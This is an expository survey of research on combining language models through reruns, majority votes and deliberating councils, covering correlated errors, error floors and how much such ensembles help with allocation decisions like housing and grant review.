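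The researchers turned medical exam questions into 8,366 yes/no questions and asked 12 models to answer them. Their method first chose OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, which were right 83.1% and 82.2% of the time in the run described. It then skipped stronger OpenAI models and chose Qwen3-235B (77.4%), followed by Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rival method that gave too much weight to differences between models chose an 8-billion-parameter Llama model second, which was right only 66.0% of the time.

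The five models chosen by the new method had a combined error rate of 16.3%, only slightly lower than the 17.0% for the five most accurate models combined. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so adding the four next-best models to it brought no visible benefit.

Adding too many models can raise the error rate. On a test of general knowledge, the researchers' method had an error rate of 14.1% with six models, but every method ended at about 17.1% with all 13. Much of the increase came from the rule for combining the answers, which looked up how often yes had been the correct answer for each pattern of yeses and noes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, but there were only 8,000 questions to learn from. An allocation office would usually have far fewer past cases with known right answers, so a simple vote may be more reliable than an elaborate rule.

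### The limit for correlated voters

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate the lowest error rate that an unlimited number of equally accurate models could reach together. They give each model a hidden score on each question, and the model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all models and reflects how hard the question is for them, while the rest is specific to each model. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part.

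With enough models, their individual parts cancel out. The majority is then wrong whenever the common part alone is below the threshold, which happens with probability

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √ρ),

where *e* is the error rate of a single model and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. No other way of combining the answers can do better under these assumptions.

In the medical test, the average latent correlation was 0.55. At that correlation, combining models that are each wrong 20% of the time would still give an error rate of about 12.8%, even with an unlimited number of models. This is because 20% of a standard normal curve lies below −0.84, dividing −0.84 by the square root of 0.55 gives −1.13, and about 12.8% of the curve lies below that point. In a test with film reviews, models were right 91 to 96% of the time and the latent correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, combining models could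 reduce a 6% error rate only to 5.1%.

The floor assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, but among the models tested, pairs from the same company tended to be more correlated than pairs from different companies. Still, errors simulated from the fitted pairwise correlations closely matched how often several models got the same medical question wrong.

The latent correlation differs from the correlation between yes/no errors, and confusing the two leads to large mistakes. With an error rate of 20%, a latent correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33 between yes/no errors. Putting 0.33 into the formula for the floor would give an error rate of about 7% instead of the correct 12.8%. The opposite mistake, putting 0.55 into the formula for the effective number of votes, would give a ceiling of 1.8 votes instead of about 3.

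### How much error can reruns remove?

Rerunning the same model is the easiest way to build an ensemble, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of the model's error is variance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this for several models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, to learn whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

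The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they measured includes some variation from the prompts. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer.

Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain that pattern, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were again more inconsistent, although about equally accurate. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4.

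Larger models were not always more consistent in their errors. In the Qwen3 family, which the team tested at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, total error fell as the models grew. Variance became a smaller share of that error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on the hardest questions, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

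The team then tested averaging. It collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Theory predicts this for independent draws, so the result mainly confirms that repeated answers behave like independent draws around the model's own average. If variance made up half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers would remove nearly all of that half and leave 52% of the total error.

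These results suggest that reruns may help more when a model reasons at length about a complicated application than when it gives a quick answer. This is an extrapolation, because the tests that separated bias from variance had known correct answers, such as exam solutions or working code. Reruns might remove a quite different share of the errors in housing or grant decisions.

Hägele and colleagues also point out that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. An office deciding who gets a flat can avoid this problem by collecting all the answers before it tells the applicants anything.

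## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Rerunning a model does not remove its consistent errors, so the benefit of combining different models depends on how much their errors differ. Researchers have measured this on exam questions, text comprehension, forecasts, law and radiology. In most of these tests, models from different companies often made the same mistakes, and a vote among them usually did no better than the best single model. Some of the measurements overstate how often models share mistakes, because a faulty answer key or an unpredictable event makes every model look wrong at once.

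### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to each multiple-choice question. The leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

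When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

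The measure ignores correct answers because accurate models agree on those without sharing any flaw. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both answer 81% of the questions correctly, so a measure of overall agreement would make them look similar.

But the measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. If two models each miss 10% of the questions, they might fail together on 1% or on 10%, and the measure could be 60% in either case. It is useless for yes/no decisions, because two wrong answers are always the same. An office that accepts or rejects applicants needs the correlation between the models' errors instead.

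Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. For an office, combining them would have given almost the same results as using either one alone.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which model features went with similar errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more likely if they shared a base architecture. On HELM, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed. By their estimates,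 this would rise to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

One possible reason is that strong models get different questions wrong than weaker models do. If strong models miss only questions with one very tempting wrong option, they will make the same errors even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

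The part of the study closest to allocation used 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. Twenty models from five companies rated all 1,800 pairings, and the researchers rated 450 by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the estimated correlation was 0.65. If every pair of models were this correlated, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 1.5 independent votes. The correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company.

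### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measured how such correlations affect a vote. The nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, Kohli had answers from 100 people and counted the most common one as correct.

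Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four collections. MNLI and SNLI contain the sentence task. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
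| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each model kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. On MNLI, correlated errors lowered the vote's accuracy by 22 percentage points.

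An office can't identify the best model without cases whose right answers it knows. A model picked at random from the nine would have been right on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average, so the vote still improved on a random choice by 4.5 points.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent models of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Agreement was still informative, because the vote was right on only 63.1% of the remaining items. But an office that skipped human review whenever all nine models agreed would get one in eleven of those cases wrong.

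More complex ways of counting the votes hardly helped. Giving accurate models more weight raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that infers each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement between models, without using the correct answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Kohli also tried weights designed to offset correlated errors. These improved results on three of the four tests but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

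Dropping a model often worked better than reweighting. Six of the nine possible removals raised accuracy on MNLI, and the largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. Changing the wording, label order or temperature made almost no difference.

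People's errors seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random and found that they carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the collection. This implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between two people, at most half the figure for models. However, the test favours people because it treats the most common human answer as correct, so it can count a mistake that most models make but not one that most people make.

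### How often does a vote beat its best member?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found a similar result. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed an answer that some model had given on about 14% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

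Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor accuracy to correlated errors, but weak models probably contributed too. The least accurate model was right on only 57.7% of the questions, and the average was about 75%. The vote was more accurate than all but the top four of the 15 models.

To see how common such results are, Donghwan Kim (2026), who was not part of the leaderboard study, tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30 in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* A majority vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

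Those figures compare the vote with a model chosen in hindsight. When Kim instead picked the best model on half of the questions and made the comparison on the other half, the shares rose to 16%, 13% and 3%. In every group, another model correctly answered some questions that the best model got wrong. But the vote could only change the best model's answer when the other two models agreed on a different one, and this replaced a right answer with a wrong one about three to four times as often as it corrected a wrong answer.

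A high diversity score can simply mean that the models are weak, so an office that looks for models that disagree may end up with weak ones. One of the five measures in Kim's audit is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Its rank correlation with low average accuracy was between 0.97 and 0.99. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the measure equals the sum of the two error rates minus the share of questions that both models get wrong. For example, two models score 55% if each misses 40% of the questions and 25% of all questions are missed by both, but 15% if those figures are 10% and 5%.

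The share of questions that both models get wrong is a better warning sign, but it was only weakly related to the benefit of voting once Kim accounted for the accuracy of all three voting models. Kim recommends measuring accuracy first, then comparing models of similar accuracy on cases that were not used to choose them.

If every model in an ensemble gets a question wrong, no weighting of their votes can produce the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1%. Turkmen and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to derive their error floor for correlated voters, so that floor may be too low for large ensembles.

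### Does it help to use another company's model?

In several tests, models from different companies shared slightly fewer errors than models from the same company. Chen compared 15 models on an easy mix of tests and on a harder mix. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. The figures below from that study come from a method that reads a model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its text.

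| Mean error correlation | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (MNLI) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easy mix | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The similarity of errors also varies widely between pairs of models, which an average doesn't show. In the nine-model test, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors was made up of models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the original nine were worth.

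Gorbett and colleagues show why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 10% of ineligible applicants. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of ineligible applicants. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both would accept 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the share further, to 2.0%. In the researchers' data, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

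A fact-checking experiment found no benefit. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four open models the same evidence on 300 claims. The models could label each claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough information. They used a form of kappa to measure how far two models were right and wrong on the same claims. Kappa was 0.78 for Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion parameters and Google's Gemma with 31 billion, but only 0.52 for the 27-billion and 9-billion versions of Qwen. Gemma and the larger Qwen both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

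Gemma and the larger Qwen were both cautious. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the attack and the jail sentence but did not name the men, so both models answered that there was not enough information. The smaller Qwen accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed it more closely. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with the smaller model, and they suggest that another prompt might change the result. A housing office could have the same problem if every model in its ensemble required documents that its staff rarely ask for.

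The researchers also tested having one model check another's findings. Using a checker from a different model family did not make the results more independent. The larger Qwen's biggest improvement, 10 percentage points, came when the more decisive small Qwen checked its findings, but the combination was right on 186 of the 300 claims, the same number as the small Qwen alone.

### Why do models share errors?

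The strongest evidence on why models make the same mistakes concerns shared context, because researchers can add or remove it. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models 169 radiology questions, once without help and once with a report that an automated system had compiled from a radiology reference source. Every model received the same report for a given question.

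The report raised the average share of models that answered a question correctly from 74% to 81%. It also made the models agree more, including on 11 questions where the most common answer was wrong. The most common answer was wrong on 16 questions without the report and on 20 with it.

The vote did slightly worse with the report, although its members did better. It was right on 149 questions, down from 153 without the report, while the best single model rose from 148 to 154. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they fit the theory that shared material makes errors less independent. An office could create the same problem by having one model summarise each application and then asking several others to judge the summary. If the summary leaves out an illness, none of the other models can take the illness into account.

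Tempting wrong answers also cause some shared mistakes. In the Colombian test, some of the questions that almost every model missed had "both" or "none of the above" as the correct answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Models also made similar errors on a statistical task in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), where the errors in estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

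Much of the overlap on real data came from one mistake. The models mistook a factor's overall link to an outcome for its effect when other factors stay the same. For example, taller children read better, but mostly because they are older. On several real datasets, the correlations between models fell when adjusted for this mistake. They stayed high on an artificial, randomised dataset, so the mistake does not explain all of the overlap. The correlations are based on only 34 estimates per model.

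Some pairs of models clearly make the same mistakes because they share an origin. On HELM, when a Llama model that can read images and a related text-only Llama both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Meta had built the image-reading model on its text-only line. Overlapping training data might explain the similarity between different companies' models, but this is still a conjecture. All large models learn from much of the same internet text, and companies use similar methods to train them on human feedback, but none of these studies varied one of those factors while holding the others fixed.

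*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, which write no text, so the way a model delivers its answer is probably not the main cause. Other possible causes include overly literal reading, unwritten marking conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human markers, but the data could not show which were responsible.

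### How much of the correlation comes from the answer key?

Error correlations are especially hard to interpret in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from a forecasting website. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

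Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses and always put the chance of heads at about 50%, with independent random deviations of about 10 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though they share no flaw, because both are about 50 points too low whenever the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high whenever it lands tails. The comparison with humans is also weak because the human figures did not come from the same questions.

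All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that they learned such biases from people. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the website's users tended to err in the same direction as the models on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five topics, and it was −0.28 for questions settled after the launch.

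The résumé study has a similar weakness. If the human rater undervalued a candidate, every model that judged the candidate correctly would appear to have made the same error. If the noise in the human ratings were as large as each model's own independent error, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5.

Models might also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. This kept the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between the models, and the mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, although some items may be hard for models and easy for people.

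Doubtful labels matter more among questions that every model got wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people gave the models' "wrong" answer. The Colombian test included an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)" and questions about a document that the models had not received. Chen's 17 maths problems may also include a few marking errors. An earlier version of Chen's marking program misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

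The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Little remained once Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every arrangement of the options.

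Most of the models on Kim and colleagues' leaderboards are now old. But Chen's 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had mean correlations of 0.46 and 0.38, close to those of Kohli's older nine. These figures show no sign that newer models have become more independent, so the age of the leaderboard models is less of a concern.

It is much less certain that the figures apply to allocation decisions. Only the résumé ratings resemble such a decision, and none of the studies measured how often models make the same errors about applicants near a cut-off. An office can't simply repeat the tests on its own decisions if those decisions have no known correct answers.

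Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to count some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An office could ask two models whether Ana has a stronger claim than Ben, and separately whether Ben has a stronger claim than Ana. A model that says yes to both must be wrong at least once, and if both models do so, they share an error. In the researchers' tests of written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted. It can't detect errors where both models consistently prefer the wrong person.

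## Do committees of models decide better than one model?

A committee can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. For example, if three models are right on 70%, 80% and 90% of cases, their average accuracy is 80%, so a joint decision that is right on 85% of cases is more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best.

### Which member should a committee beat?

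A committee should be compared with what an office would do without one. If the office knows which model is best, it would use that model, so a committee is worthwhile only if it does better. If the office can't tell the models apart, it would in effect pick one at random and could expect the average member's accuracy.

The strongest argument for a committee is that many allocation decisions have no reference answer, so nobody knows which model is best. Even if a committee never beats its best member, it protects the office from unknowingly relying on its worst. In the nine-judge and Colombian law tests, the committees' votes beat the average model but at most matched the best one.

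The argument weakens once an office has some cases with known answers, such as old applications that a points rule settles. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 85%, with independent errors. If a coin toss settles ties, a test on 20 known cases would identify the better model about 68% of the time, and a test on 100 would do so about 86% of the time.

When no correct answers are known, researchers can measure only how stable a committee's decisions are, not whether they are more accurate than a single model's.

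### Voting without discussion

The simplest committee takes a vote among independent answers. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested whether such a vote improves when the voters receive different prompts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem in a 50-problem contest at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad up to eight times, and a vote weighted by confidence chose the answer. When every attempt used the same prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

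Nitarach then replaced some copies of the prompt with three alternatives, with instructions to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it. Replacing three, five and six of the eight copies gave scores of 40, 40 and 38. Each mix ran only once, so these scores are indistinguishable from the original result. They show no benefit from varied prompts, but they don't support Nitarach's stronger claim that more variety makes the results steadily worse. The choice of model mattered much more, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts.

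Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the errors independent, leaving nothing for varied prompts to improve. The calculation behind this can't support it. For a problem with *v* correct attempts out of *N*, and *p* = *v*/*N*, Nitarach estimates the correlation as

[*v*(*v* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)) − *p*²] / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Substituting *v*/*N* for *p* reduces this to −1/(*N* − 1). Eight attempts therefore always give −0.14, no matter which were right, even if the model's attempts tended to fail together.

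Another possible explanation is that the alternative prompts were weaker. When all eight attempts used the same alternative prompt, the scores were 37, 39 and 36, though again from single runs. The prompts also called for different strategies, so the test is only weak evidence about averaging over equivalent wordings of a housing policy. It also measured accuracy on a task that was not an allocation.

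The evidence for committees is somewhat better in forecasting. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses a tournament that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in early 2026. AI forecasting programs, or bots, competed with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. A score of zero meant a tie with the professionals, and a negative score meant the professionals did better.

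The top bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so the comparison does not depend on picking the best bot in hindsight. But the differences are uncertain, since the main ten-bot team scored −1.25 with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes the top bot's score. GreeneiBot2, which won the bot tournament, also already combined the results of several runs, so not all the bots were single models.

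Adding many more bots made the forecasts worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. These tournaments measured accuracy, not whether the same bots would give the same forecasts again, and none of the questions were about who should receive a scarce good.

### How a deliberating committee works

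In a deliberating committee, the members read and answer one another before the decision. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each member answers the question alone.
2. A program shows each member the others' answers, often without names.
3. The members criticise the answers and may revise their own. The exchange can continue for several rounds.
4. The members vote, the program averages their scores, or a chair (one model that reads everything) writes the final decision.

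Discussion can correct errors that voting cannot. Suppose five models assess a housing application, and only one takes into account a doctor's letter on page nine. The other four would outvote it. If they can read its reasons, they may check the letter and change their answers.

Errors can spread in the same way. If one model misreads a date and the others copy the error, five answers that might have differed now contain the same mistake. Voting theory assumes that errors are independent, and discussion can make them dependent. A unanimous result after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than five models reaching the same answer separately.

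### The ophthalmology councils

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) found that councils of models gave better answers through discussion than their average member did. They tested three councils of four models each on 100 invented cases of eye disease, asking for a diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan.

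The researchers adapted LLM Council, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Each of the four models answered alone, then ranked all four anonymous answers, including its own. A chair model read the answers and rankings and wrote a final answer. The members did not revise their answers, so this was a short form of deliberation. Each case took nine model calls: four answers, four rankings and one final answer.

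Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared the results with answers written by experts. It also judged whether following each answer could harm the patient.

| Council | Correct diagnoses: council | Average member | Best member | Harmful answers: council | Average member | Safest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 95% | 90.8% | 95% | 10% | 22.5% | 7% |
| Faster commercial models | 96% | 86.5% | 95% | 16% | 31.8% | 9% |
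| Open models | 91% | 83.2% | 92% | 22% | 38.5% | 28% |

All three councils clearly beat their average member. One council matched its best member in accuracy, one was a point higher and one was a point lower. Two councils did worse on harm than their safest member, and one did better. When a second model, o4-mini, judged the same answers, each council was one or two points more accurate than its best member but gave more harmful answers than its safest one.

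The councils' final diagnoses were about as accurate as those of their best member, even though no one had told the chair which member that was. In the council of faster models, GPT-5.2 was right in 95 cases, and the council was right in all of these and one more. A method that reliably found the best of four answers would be useful to an office that has no reference answer.

Treatment plans lost some content in the summary. In eight cases, that same council gave a harmful answer although GPT-5.2's answer was safe, while the reverse happened once. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that agreement favours recommendations that several members make, so the summary can drop an important step that only one member proposed. Omissions alone accounted for 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% of the individual models'. But the councils gave fewer harmful answers overall, and harm from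 omissions alone occurred in about 10% of their answers, compared with 14% for individual models.

The study does not show how much of the gain came from the reviews and the summary, because it did not include a plain vote on the first answers. It also did not test one model using nine calls to check its own work. The researchers measured accuracy and harm but did not repeat the process to test stability. The task was not an allocation, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another.

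### The grant-review council

A council built on the same program failed at reviewing grant proposals, a task closer to allocation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) used six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder in the United Kingdom. They made 42 kinds of damaging change, such as inflating a budget, removing key staff or leaving abbreviations unexplained. Some changes were to the funder's call for proposals, so that an application no longer fitted it.

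The researchers compared three ways of reviewing proposals with the small open model gpt-oss-20b. In a single pass, the model read the whole proposal and wrote one review. In a council, five "personas", including a cost analyst, a methodological sceptic and an impact champion, wrote reviews and ranked one another's before a chair combined the reviews. The third method split the proposal into four groups of related sections and reviewed each group separately.

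| Method | Score for finding the flaw | Reliability of repeated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Council of personas | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Section by section | 0.29 | 0.50 |

A review earned one point for criticising the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it, and half a point for an unclear mention. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflected real differences between proposals rather than noise between repeated reviews. About nine-tenths of the variation in the council's scores was noise. The council cost more than a single pass but did not find more flaws or give steadier scores.

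Reviewing section by section also took more calls, each with less text. Harshness doesn't seem to explain why this method detected more flaws, although its scores were about 1.2 points lower on a scale of one to six, which may reflect harsher reviews. In reviews of two of the proposals, 48% of its comments were negative, compared with 42% for the single pass, which found far fewer flaws.

The ophthalmology councils combined models from four companies, while all five grant reviewers were the same model with different instructions. Telling a model to be sceptical changes what it looks for but adds no knowledge or reading ability. All three methods missed almost all the flaws in clarity, such as unexplained abbreviations. The chair's instructions to give less weight to unusual comments may also have removed correct criticisms that only one persona made. The experiment did not test these explanations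 separately.

Thorne and colleagues also used a committee of three other models to mark the reviews, with the models voting on whether each review had found the flaw. On 50 examples that a person also marked, two of the three models matched the person every time, so the majority did too. The vote was much better than the third model, but no better than either of the other two.

The trial measured both accuracy and stability. It covered only part of an allocation decision, since the methods scored proposals but did not have to choose which to fund. It used one small model and six proposals from one university, so the result is a reason for caution about personas more than a general finding about committees.

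### How discussion magnifies small differences

A discussion feeds each round's answers into the next, so a small initial difference can grow. Suppose a committee splits 52 to 48 in favour of an option under one wording of a case, and 48 to 52 under another. If each round increases the distance from an even split by 10%, after 20 rounds the committee will be at about 63 to 37 under the first wording and 37 to 63 under the second. The difference between the wordings will have grown from four points to about 27, whereas averaging the first answers would have kept it at four.

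Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested whether this happens in practice. Five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each of three options. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and the governance of AI.

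To separate the effects of wording from random variation, the researchers ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on a single chip, with settings that made a repeated discussion produce the same text each time. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings by an AI model and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

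Exact repeats produced identical discussions, but discussions of different versions of a scenario diverged and often ended in different recommendations. This was especially common in one scenario each on health, income, speech and climate. An office could therefore get the same decision on every rerun and still get a different one after someone changed the layout of the form.

Shimao and colleagues measured the drift by averaging the five agents' preferences in each round. They then calculated the distance between these averages for every pair of versions and took the mean, *D*(*t*), for each round *t*. The growth rate λ is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of *D*(*t*) from round 3 to round 20. If λ is positive, the discussions move apart, with the distance multiplied by about *e*^λ each round. λ was positive in nearly all the scenarios, whether or not the agents had different roles.

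Harmless rewording changed some recommendations even when the same committees gave independent judgments once, without discussion. Discussion tended to add to this inconsistency, particularly in the health, income and climate scenarios mentioned above, although in some cases rewording changed fewer recommendations with discussion than without it.

The researchers also tested commercial models, this time repeating the same prompt at temperature zero, which does not guarantee identical output. The table shows results for one health scenario, with about 20 runs of each committee. The last column follows from the growth rate.

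| Committee | Growth rate λ | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, five roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Five models, five roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed ones combined it with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Giving the agents roles, such as defending rights or security, increased divergence in the single-model committees but reduced it in the mixed ones. Mixing models can help a vote by making errors less alike, but it does not reliably make a committee more stable, since the mixed committees without roles diverged fastest.

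Growth rates don't show how far apart the runs were at the start or how many ended in a different decision. A committee whose runs start out almost identical can have a high growth rate and still finish in close agreement.

The chair, whose role was to bring the arguments together, also appeared to increase divergence. In the health scenario, removing the chair slowed the growth of divergence more than removing any other role. Removing it had an effect in the same direction in all five scenarios tested, but the evidence was strong in only two. A chair may magnify differences because its summary influences what every other agent writes next.

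Shortening the agents' memory made discussions more stable. Normally the agents could read the last 15 arguments, or about three rounds. Reducing this to three arguments slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested, and reducing it to one did so in both scenarios where the researchers tried it. This supports the idea that differences grow because agents keep reacting to earlier arguments. But an agent that remembers less may miss a good argument, and the study did not measure whether the decisions became better or worse.

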